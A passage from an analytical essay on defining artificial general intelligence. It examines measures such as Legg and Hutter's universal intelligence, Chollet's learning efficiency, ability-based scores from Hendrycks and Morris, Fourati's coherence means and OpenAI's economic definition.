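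- *μ* is an environment, such as a maze or a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward we should expect the agent to collect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
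- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that collected rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 would score 0.2 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.25. An agent that collected 0.2, 1 and 1 would score about 0.21. The second agent has mastered two of the three environments but scores lower because it does badly in the simplest one.

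Simpler environments get more weight, much as scientists favour simpler explanations. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch result doesn't apply, and some agents can score higher than others.

The formula doesn't refer to people. A person, a crow and a chess program would each have a score, and the scale would be the same if humans had never existed. But the formula has no pass mark, so it doesn't determine which scores are high enough for AGI. The obvious pass mark is the human score, which would bring back the human comparator, though only to set the pass mark and not the scale.

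Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that simulates an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program, but we can't always tell whether a running program will ever stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. In addition, *K* depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. In a passage Goldfeder and colleagues quote, Legg and Hutter acknowledged "various practical challenges" in turning their definition into a usable test.

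Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible, since no finite system could perform strongly in every computable environment. They misread the definition, which gives a scale for comparing agents and doesn't require strong performance in every environment. The better agent in my example collected nothing in one environment.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a stated scope of tasks. His measure accounts for the knowledge a system starts with, the experience it has had, and how far the new problems differ from the ones it practised on.

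Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge, and both learn to solve 80% of a new kind of puzzle. If one needed five examples and the other needed five million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's standard. A program would get little credit if its programmers had written the solution into it beforehand. The measure separates capacity from exposure. Subasioglu and Subasioglu complained that performance scores mix up the two. Chollet's formal version relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so practical tests can only approximate it. His ARC-AGI puzzles are an attempt to do so, and the third set features in claims that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI.

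A definition of general intelligence still has to specify which tasks count. Chollet chooses the tasks and domains that fit within human experience. He calls competence across them "generality", though he says it is general only "in a limited sense". He reserves "universality" for competence at any task that something could practically tackle in our universe, and leaves open whether human intelligence is universal.

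Some evidence suggests that human intelligence isn't general in this sense. Chollet cites experiments on the travelling salesperson problem, in which people look for the shortest route through a set of points. When the experimenters asked for the *longest* route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. People are also very bad at thinking in four dimensions.

Chollet's definition uses humans to set which tasks count, but not how efficiently a machine can learn them. A machine could fail across the whole human scope or learn faster than people do, and Chollet sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper limit. His choice of scope therefore leaves open whether AGI is possible.

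### Whether people are general

Yampolskiy wants to stop using "human-level AI" and "AGI" interchangeably. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Humans cannot learn some things efficiently, so they are not general, and human-level AI may fall short of AGI. To show that a task is beyond humans, he suggests estimating how fast people could learn it and checking whether 120 years would be enough.

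His distinction is consistent, but the standard is extremely high. To match both the copier and the contrarian given the same evidence, an agent would have to predict both that *c* matches *b* and that it doesn't. Yampolskiy limits the standard to what is "efficiently learnable", which helps only if he also specifies how much evidence the agent may use.

He also infers too much from the definition. Since an AGI in his sense could learn everything that can be learned, he says it would already be a superintelligence, far beyond human intelligence. He concludes that the debate over how quickly AI would go from AGI to superintelligence "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions", meaning an abrupt change. But this breaks the conservativeness rule, under which a stipulated definition cannot establish new facts. If AGI and superintelligence are the same by definition, no time passes between them,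 but engineers who had human-level AI might still need a century to build one.

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two reasons for calling people general. One is that an average educated person can do a wide range of things, and the other is that people can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. They say both make the mistake of "circularly defining generality in human terms" and then holding humanity up as the best example of it.

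If "general" means "as broad as people", then people are trivially general, but that is harmless in a unit of measurement. From 1889 to 1960 a metre was by definition the distance between two marks on a metal bar kept near Paris. The marks were trivially a metre apart, but people could still use the bar to measure other things. It would have been a mistake to present the bar's length as a discovery, or as proof that the bar was unusually long. Goldfeder and colleagues are right to object when someone infers "people can learn anything" from "people are as broad as people".

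They argue against the second claim by pointing out that Magnus Carlsen, the world's best chess player, is good at chess compared with other people, but ordinary computers can easily run programs that beat him. They conclude that evolution made us specialists, and that we have an "illusion of generality" because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

They would replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks outside the human domain. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They prefer to divide the work among specialized systems, and say that the same AI shouldn't both predict how proteins fold and do our laundry.

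This definition still measures AI against people. Taken literally, it is also impossible to satisfy, because people can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and nothing can exceed perfect play. Requiring the system only to match people where they can't be beaten would easily fix this. The term "useful", which Goldfeder and colleagues admit they haven't defined, is harder to fix. They criticise definitions based on performance for needing an ever-growing set of tests, but anyone who measures the speed of learning must also decide which new tasks to set.

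### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had made the same case in December 2025 on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes LeCun's remarks and Hassabis's reply.

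Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he said that, in theory, the architecture of a general system could learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that human brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines in this sense. He replied to LeCun's complaint that people are terrible at chess by saying it was amazing that they had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

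The argument from Turing machines is weak. With enough memory, a home computer could also run any program, but nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. Running a program is different from learning which program to run. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they doubt is obvious, people have too little memory, time and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

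Hassabis's point about the 747 is much stronger. Our ancestors never needed to design airliners, so our evolved abilities must extend well beyond the tasks that shaped them. LeCun needs an account of specialisation that allows for this. Goldfeder and colleagues partly provide one by granting that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

If we apply Chalmers's test and stop using the word "general", much of the disagreement disappears. LeCun can accept that people learn an enormous variety of things, and Hassabis can accept that people could never learn most possible functions. LeCun also expects machines to reach what many people would call AGI. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* notes that he denies there is any such thing as AGI, yet expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent".

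The two sides still disagree about methods and dates, but that disagreement doesn't depend on what "general" means. LeCun told the podcast that people who expect AGI within a year or two are delusional, and that models which work by breaking the world into tokens won't get there. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, had said that month that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028.

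### General as in "general store"

The simplest reply to LeCun is that "general" never meant "universal". A general store sells many kinds of goods, but not every kind. Early writers on AGI mostly used the word this way. Goertzel denied that any real intelligence could be totally general, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's 2014 description of machines with "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". A machine could substitute for humans without having a dog's sense of smell or being able to solve the halting problem.

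I think this reply defeats the argument that AGI is impossible because no system can do every task. But anyone who uses "general" in this sense still has to say how broad a system's abilities must be.

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are only arguing about a word. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a field, and that a human standard can lead researchers to imitate people instead of doing something more useful. That may be a good reason to choose another goal, but it is no reason to think human-level intelligence is impossible to achieve.

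### General relative to which tasks?

Majumdar takes a middle position, in which a system counts as an AGI only relative to four things: a family of tasks, a distribution of how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. The system must also satisfy nine conditions, including breadth, transfer from one task to another, and robustness.

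He first proves that whether a system counts as an AGI can depend on the distribution of tasks it is tested on. A system that does well on one task and badly on another will pass if every test uses the first task and fail if every test uses the second. This is correct, and it is a useful warning against calling a system "an AGI" without naming the tasks. But most abilities depend on the choice of tasks in this way. For example, we license competent drivers who might fail a test held entirely on icy mountain roads.

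Majumdar therefore goes too far when he calls forecasts of AGI "category errors". His objection applies only to forecasts that don't specify the tasks and the standard. METR's definition, which requires expert-level automation of most non-physical work, at least begins to specify them.

Majumdar next claims that *arbitrarily small* changes in the distribution can stop a system from being an AGI, but his proof doesn't support this. Suppose a system must succeed on 90% of tasks and actually succeeds on 99%. If we replace 1% of the tasks with ones it always fails, it still succeeds on about 98%. We would have to replace more than 9% to bring it below 90%. Majumdar's own theorem requires the change to be larger than the failure rate that the definition allows, so the change can be arbitrarily small only if that rate is zero. A later proof about robustness contains a similar mistake, because it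 works only if the definition allows no failures.

Majumdar claims that no computable procedure can certify AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

This can't show that AGI is impossible, because Majumdar has to assume that at least one system satisfies his definition. If none did, a certifier could be right by always answering "no".

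The proof also has a gap. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever, but Majumdar considers only systems that stay within a fixed budget. With 1,000 tasks limited to one hour each, an examiner could run a system on all of them in 1,000 hours and count the successes. With infinitely many tasks, exact certification might still be impossible, but a random sample would give a good estimate. Testing 10,000 randomly chosen tasks would usually give an estimate within about one percentage point of the true success rate.

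Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every program, so an examiner can still establish facts about a particular one. Majumdar infers that plans for an AI to improve itself repeatedly are ill-posed if they rely on the AI certifying its own generality. But an AI could improve itself by keeping the changes that raise its test scores, without proving that it is an AGI.

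### A comparison with Russell's paradox

A more radical objection is that "human-level intelligence" has no coherent meaning, much like Bertrand Russell's 1901 example of the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. If this set contains itself, then it doesn't, and if it doesn't, then it does. Mathematicians removed the contradiction by no longer letting every description define a set. One of the new rules lets them use a description to select members from a set they already have.

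Defining AGI by human abilities might seem to raise a similar problem. People can think about how they think, then think about that, and so on, and each step could count as a new ability. No list of human abilities would then be complete, so "human-level" would be undefined, and calling AGI impossible would make no more sense than calling it possible.

But a collection can be well defined even if nobody can finish listing it. Every whole number has another after it, and the set of whole numbers contains no contradiction. Russell derived a contradiction from his set, whereas the argument about human abilities shows only that they are open-ended. Self-reference isn't enough to cause a paradox either, since the sentence "this sentence has five words" refers to itself and is true.

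The human-level definition can also follow the mathematicians' rule. We could start with the huge but finite set of all written questions of up to 1,000 characters, and select those that a stated group of people can answer. Schools and employers already compare people's abilities without first listing everything people can do.

The comparison does support choosing the tasks from an existing set, such as the work in job descriptions. Someone would still have to decide which jobs to include and how well a machine must do them, and job descriptions wouldn't cover everything people can learn.

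## Defining AGI by the tasks a system can do

If AGI is defined by a list of tasks, testing can show whether a system meets the definition. But someone must first decide which tasks to list, how much each one counts, whose performance sets the standard, how reliably a system must succeed, how to combine the results, and how much of the list is enough. Two people who make any of these choices differently can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is an AGI.

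*Task coverage* is the share of the list that a system performs to the required standard:

*C*(*m*) = Σ *w*(*t*) × *d*(*m*, *t*), summed over every task *t* in *T*

- *T* is the list of tasks.
- *w*(*t*) is the weight of task *t*. The weights add up to 1.
- *d*(*m*, *t*) is 1 if system *m* succeeds on at least a share *r* of its attempts at the task, and 0 if it doesn't. The share *r* is the reliability threshold.

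An attempt succeeds if its result is at least as good as the comparator's. A system *m* is an AGI if it is an artefact and its coverage, *C*(*m*), is at least *c*, the minimum that the definition requires.

Suppose the list has 100 tasks with equal weights. A system succeeds 95% of the time on 60 of them, 60% of the time on 30, and never on the other 10. It covers 90% of the list at a 50% success threshold, but only 60% at a 90% threshold. If the definition requires 80% coverage, the system is an AGI at the lower threshold but not at the higher one, even though its behavior is the same. A third measure, its average success rate, is 75%.

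### Which tasks to list

A short list of hard tasks is easy to test and understand. Marcus once proposed five, including following a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a long program without bugs, and he later expanded the idea for a bet with the researcher Miles Brundage. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, objects that passing all five may not show that a system is an AGI, even though failing some may show that it isn't. Engineers could design a system for those five tasks that can do little else.

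A long and varied list makes this harder. Morris and colleagues want the list to consist of tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score. Since nobody can write down everything a general system could do, they also want testers to keep adding new tasks. New tasks protect against systems trained to pass the known tests, but they also let a critic add whatever the latest system can't do. Testers can prevent that by deciding in advance how they will choose new tasks, for example by drawing them at random from a large pool.

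One sign of a bad task list is that a system passes it and then fails at ordinary tasks of the same kind. Another is that the score changes a lot when testers reword the questions.

A definition can list tests of the abilities that tasks require, rather than the tasks themselves. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus, take this approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. It puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

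Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the broad abilities and made each worth 10% of the total score. The table shows how many points out of ten they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) on each ability.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
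| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall how yesterday's story ended | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
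| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026, their website still gave scores only for these two models, so we can't tell from the table how newer systems would do.

A list of abilities helps engineers find out why a system fails. If a system can't organise an office move, a separate memory test may show whether it forgot the instructions. But a score on an ability test is only indirect evidence of whether the system can organise the move. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) use a similar list in a later DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, and admit that researchers still have to demonstrate how each ability affects practical work. They say that ability tests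 can't replace tests of the job people will use the system for.

### How much each task counts

Equal weights are simple, and they make it hard to accuse anyone of favouring a particular system. But how much each subject counts depends on how the author divides up the list. If arithmetic is one item and poetry is split into ten, poetry counts ten times as much.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide memory into three abilities, so it makes up 30% of the total score, while reasoning makes up 10%. If they had treated long-term storage and retrieval as one ability and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

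Weights could also reflect how often people do each task, but tying shoelaces would then count for more than heart surgery. An author who cares about economic effects might weight tasks by the wages people earn for them. The choice of weights is a problem when an equally defensible set would change whether a system counts as AGI.

If a definition of AGI requires full coverage, the weights given to its items affect how far a system seems to be from AGI, but not whether it is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, say that only a score of 100% signifies AGI, and a system gets 100% only by passing every item, however much each one counts.

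### Whose performance sets the standard

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by how well they perform and how broad their abilities are. They call a system "general" if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The general column shows their ratings from September 2023.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
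| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
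| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet |

A system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so it can perform far above that rating on some of them. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the competent level but was still at the emerging level on most other tasks. Morris and colleagues think the competent level best matches most existing definitions of AGI.

From the competent level upwards, a system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill. This makes sense for translation from Finnish, since a program that knew ten Finnish words would beat most people. Todd supports the same choice in *Do we already have AGI?*, saying that beating a randomly selected person isn't very interesting because employers don't hire people at random.

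But this comparison group changes from task to task. A competent AGI has to match the median translator at translation, the median programmer at programming, and so on for most cognitive tasks. No person can do that, so the existence of human brains doesn't prove that a single system could.

Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid this problem by choosing a single well-educated adult as the comparator. They say they are looking for abilities that such people often have, not the combined knowledge of all educated people. Even so, their sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the value of a constant in an integral. Most graduates would probably miss at least one. They explain that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, which is a much higher standard than "well-educated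 adult" suggests.

To find out what people can do, someone has to test them. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier frameworks, including the one from Hendrycks's team, lack robust comparisons with human performance. They propose a procedure with three stages:

1. Test the system on many unpublished tasks covering ten mental faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition.
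2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

They illustrate the method with imaginary systems and don't report results for any real one.

Percentile scores in ten separate faculties can mislead when taken together. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in every faculty can match the abilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half may be made up of different people each time. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median in all ten, so a system just above the median in each would outperform only about one person in a thousand in all ten. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others,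 so the real figure would be higher, but still less than half. A system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would be much more impressive, because at most 1% of people could beat it in any one faculty, and therefore at most 10% could beat it in at least one of the ten.

The people a system is compared with also need a time limit and a set of tools. A reader of Todd's article points out that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with mathematical software. Morris and colleagues suggest allowing whatever tools people would use in practice. For example, to decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, we might compare it with a person driving a car that has modern safety aids.

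### How often the system has to succeed

A 50% success threshold is useful for finding the limits of what a system can do. It may even be enough for practical purposes if the results are easy to check. A program that finds a correct proof half the time will almost certainly find one within ten independent attempts, and a proof checker can reject the incorrect ones.

Long projects need much greater reliability at each step. If a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the job correctly about 36% of the time. At 60% per step, it will succeed about once in 27,000 attempts. A low threshold is therefore misleading if the list breaks real jobs into small tasks and scores each one separately.

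People make mistakes, so a threshold of 100% success would exclude them. One solution is to require the system to succeed at each task as often as the people it is compared with. It could then fail often at predicting next month's share prices, but almost never at adding up a bill.

Some authors prefer numerical thresholds. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) rates systems on five levels. The lowest level requires a score of at least 0.95 on scripted workflows, while the next requires, among other things, 60% success with at least three software tools when conditions change slightly. These are defaults and can be higher in particular fields. The scale also measures how quickly a system improves itself, and examiners must publish the rate they require before the audit begins. Publishing requirements in advance is a good rule for every threshold, because it stops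 anyone from adjusting the standard to suit the results.

If a slightly different threshold would change the verdict, examiners should report coverage at several thresholds. In the 100-task example, coverage falls from 90% to 60% when the threshold rises above 60%, then stays at 60% until the threshold passes 95%.

### How to combine the scores

When scores are averaged, a system's strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on their own total score for this reason. A system that scored 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

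Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, offers a total that penalises uneven abilities. He uses a family of averages called generalised means:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores, and *p* determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further.

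Suppose a system scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another. Its ordinary average is 50, its geometric mean is 30, and its harmonic mean is 18. A system that scored 50 on both would get 50 by all three methods.

Fourati calculates the mean for every value of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. He applies this method to the scores from Hendrycks's team, but his ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, while theirs is 57%.

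| Way of combining | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Halfway to the geometric mean (*p* = 0.5) | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

The same GPT-5 is thus more than halfway to AGI by one measure and less than a quarter of the way by the other. Fourati considers the lower figure more reliable, but it depends on two choices he made.

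A geometric mean multiplies scores together, so GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage should make its mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number. The figure of 16% depends heavily on that number. If a zero had counted as 1%, the geometric mean would have been nearly 40%.

The range of *p* is also a choice. Extending it down to −3 would cut GPT-5's final score to 12%, because the mean is practically zero for all the extra values. Using only the values from 0 to 1 would raise the score to about 45%.

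Fourati supports his measure with results from ARC-AGI-2, the second set of Chollet's puzzles, on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. These scores are closer to the 24% his measure gives GPT-5 than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because easier puzzles would have produced higher percentages. His better argument, from psychology, is that poor working memory limits people's reasoning, so a serious weakness in one ability can undermine others that seem strong.

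But applying his measure to people shows that this doesn't always happen. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, earned a university degree and wrote books. If we give her zero for visual and auditory processing and full marks for the other eight abilities, her ordinary average is 80%, but Fourati's method gives her about 28%, only slightly more than GPT-5. She could read by touch, so her blindness didn't prevent her from learning what other people learn from print. Whether one ability can make up for another is a factual question, and the answer may be different for memory and for sight, in which case no single value of *p* could be right for both.

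*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter rule. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning and memory, and requires the lowest score in each family to pass that family's threshold. This makes sense when every ability on the list is indispensable. But a single badly designed test can make a capable system fail, so examiners need to be very confident in all their tests.

### How much coverage is enough

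Morris and colleagues decline to specify what percentage of tasks an AGI must be able to do. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. But they also say that we can show a system isn't an AGI at a given level by identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. If an AGI only had to do 95% of tasks, failing a few wouldn't rule a system out. The two statements are consistent only if some tasks are so basic that no AGI could fail them.

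Requiring full coverage is simpler, but on a list of 10,000 tasks, one question with a wrong answer in the marking scheme could prevent any system from ever qualifying. Full coverage also might not be sufficient. Todd suspects that a system could score 100% on the tests from Hendrycks's team and still not be an AGI, because some important abilities are hard to test.

If the definition requires less than full coverage, it matters which tasks the system fails. The ten failures in the 100-task example might be ten obscure card games, or they might include learning from mistakes and noticing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues regard these two abilities as prerequisites for generality, and raise the possibility of making some tasks compulsory. A definition that requires 90% coverage and a short list of compulsory tasks would let a system fail some minor tasks but not the essential ones.

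### Whether categories from human tests fit machines

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how test scores vary among people. People who can multiply large numbers in their heads usually do well on other reasoning tests too, so skill at arithmetic is some evidence of wider ability in a person, but not in a pocket calculator. A test can therefore measure a broad ability in people without measuring the same ability in machines. Morris and colleagues warn that researchers must check whether psychological tests are suitable for computers before using them.

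One test from Hendrycks's team, in which the system has to find the letter missing from "do_r", shows the difficulty. GPT-4 did badly at such questions because it took in text as tokens, which often contain several letters. A person who couldn't answer would probably be unable to read, but GPT-4 could read and summarise an article.

Hendrycks's team can fairly reply that their score is partly independent of the theory. A system that does every task on the list has shown it can do them, whatever the structure of its mind. The theory matters when we draw conclusions about tasks that aren't on the list. If a person passes ten varied memory tests, we can infer that they will probably remember a dental appointment, because we know a lot about how human memory works. We have less reason to expect this of a machine that passes the same tests.

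Researchers could investigate whether machines' abilities divide into the same ten groups as people's by looking for patterns in the scores of many AI systems, as psychologists did with human scores. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies finding that systems trained with more computing power tend to be better at many things at once. This suggests that machines may have something like a general factor, but not that their abilities divide into those ten groups. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition don't matter for machines, and they expect machines to develop abilities that don't fit their own list. Their example of an ability that machines already have and people lack is perception by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light.

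The human categories also affect which methods a system may use. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools such as web search in their tests of general knowledge. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses search to make up for unreliable recall, or rereads a huge amount of text because it can't store new memories. They want to know whether a system has the abilities that underlie human performance, not just whether it can complete a task in some other way.

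Marking a system down for using workarounds makes part of the definition a test of whether the system works like a human, rather than whether it performs at a human level. Someone who checks facts in an encyclopaedia still gets them right. It is also unclear which workarounds should count against a system. A model that writes out its reasoning in steps is making up for what it can't work out in one go, and few people would forbid that. Hendrycks's team object to these workarounds partly for a practical reason, because they are inefficient and break down on work that lasts for days or weeks. But examiners could test for this by setting tasks that last for weeks. Systems whose workarounds break down would fail those tasks, and there would be no reason to mark down the ones that succeed.

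Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They recognise that this can defeat the purpose of an ability test, because a system that looks up historical events isn't showing what it remembers. This problem doesn't arise if AGI is defined by whether the system gets the answer right.

### Cognitive and physical tasks

Most task-based definitions of AGI leave out physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Morris and colleagues say that physical abilities make a system more general but aren't required for AGI. Chen and colleagues' example of Stephen Hawking supports the exclusion.

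The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that cognitive tasks can be separated from physical ones, and the frameworks partly support her. Burnell and colleagues count control of a body or robot as part of generation, one of the *cognitive* abilities on their list. Hendrycks's team exclude motor skills but test reaction times and how quickly a system can draw circles with a mouse pointer. Many jobs also mix the two kinds of task. A cook decides what a sauce needs by tasting it, and a nurse may notice that something is wrong while helping a patient sit up.

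The doubt covers two problems. The first is that a machine may need a body to *learn* about the world, even for tasks that it can later do by typing. Morris and colleagues accept that this may be true of some tasks. Even if it is, the definition doesn't need to change, because systems without a body will fail those tasks when examiners test them.

The second problem is deciding which tasks belong on the list, which testing cannot settle. A definition could avoid the word "cognitive" by including whatever a person can do through a screen, keyboard, microphone and loudspeaker. Examiners could apply this rule without a theory of the mind. It would include diagnosing a patient by video but exclude helping a patient sit up. Because the definition would leave out some of what people mean by intelligence, anyone who used it to announce an AGI should say that the claim covers only work done remotely.

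### Whether a task list avoids the circularity

A task-based definition makes the possibility of AGI an empirical question. If we replace "AGI" with its definition, "AGI is possible" becomes "some artefact can cover at least a share *c* of the tasks in *T*, at reliability *r*, by the standard of the chosen people". We can't work out from the list of tasks whether this is true, just as nobody could have worked out from the definition that GPT-4 would get no points for on-the-spot reasoning and GPT-5 would get seven.

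The choice of tasks can still rule out AGI. People value some things partly because a human does them, such as keeping a lonely neighbour company or, for some audiences, singing live. If the system must do every task on the list, and the list includes one that only a human can do by definition, AGI is logically impossible. Todd explicitly excludes such tasks when he describes AI that could do most economically important work. Requiring the system to do only 95% of the tasks would also avoid the problem, provided human-only tasks made up less than 5% of the total.

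A task-based definition can more easily rule AGI out than guarantee that AGI is possible, but a short list of tasks with a low threshold comes close to a guarantee. If machines have already done the tasks, "AGI" is only a new name for existing systems.

People also have to judge whom to compare a system with and which abilities to test. Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from human psychology because they regard humans as the only existing example of general intelligence. This would be circular only if they used the list to prove that people are generally intelligent, but they use it to assess machines, which can fail the test.

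Someone who thinks the list of tasks leaves out something important can name a missing task, and examiners can add it and test systems on it. But adding tasks won't satisfy critics such as Feser, who think intelligence is more than performance.

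## Defining AGI by economic capability

The labour market already puts a price on many tasks, so anyone who defines AGI by paid work can use those prices to decide how much each ability counts, such as arithmetic relative to poetry. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which is still on its website, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most of the words in this definition can be read in more than one way, so it is less measurable than it looks.

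### The charter's wording

"Highly autonomous" presumably means that the machine works with little supervision. Without this condition, an excavator would count towards AGI, since it digs far better than people do, even though it needs a driver. But OpenAI doesn't say how much supervision is allowed. Suppose a program drafts contracts in seconds, and a lawyer who used to spend a day on each one now spends ten minutes checking it. Measured by the hours she saves, the program does nearly all the work, but it cannot do the job alone because she still has to check every contract.

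The charter uses the plural "systems", which could allow many narrow programs to qualify together. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft, which became public as a trial exhibit, uses the singular "a highly autonomous system", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The change may be accidental, but on a strict reading only the contract requires one system to do everything.

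Fortune (2025) paraphrases OpenAI's definition as performing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks as well or better than a human". This lowers the standard from outperforming people to matching them, and it leaves out physical work, which OpenAI's own wording does not exclude. If work that needs hands made up 55% of the total value, a program without a body could never meet OpenAI's definition, however intelligent it was, but at 45% it could qualify by outperforming people at nearly all the rest.

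The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter also leaves out cost. A program that kept a shop's accounts perfectly for $1 million a month would outperform the bookkeeper, but no shop would buy it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argues that customers care about the price of a completed task.

Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks what "most people" means in the charter's definition. This slightly misreads the definition, because "most" applies to the work. But the charter doesn't say whether the system must beat the average adult or the people who do the work for a living.

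"Most" also has to be measured in some unit, such as jobs or wages. Suppose a company has 60 packers who earn $20,000 a year each and 40 engineers who earn $60,000. A machine that replaced every packer would do 60% of the jobs but account for only a third of the wages. The phrase "economically valuable" suggests measuring work by wages or by the price of what people produce. None of these measures covers unpaid work. A father's care for his own children isn't counted, but if he and a neighbour paid each other to look after each other's children, the measured amount of economically valuable work would rise.

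### From jobs to economic effects

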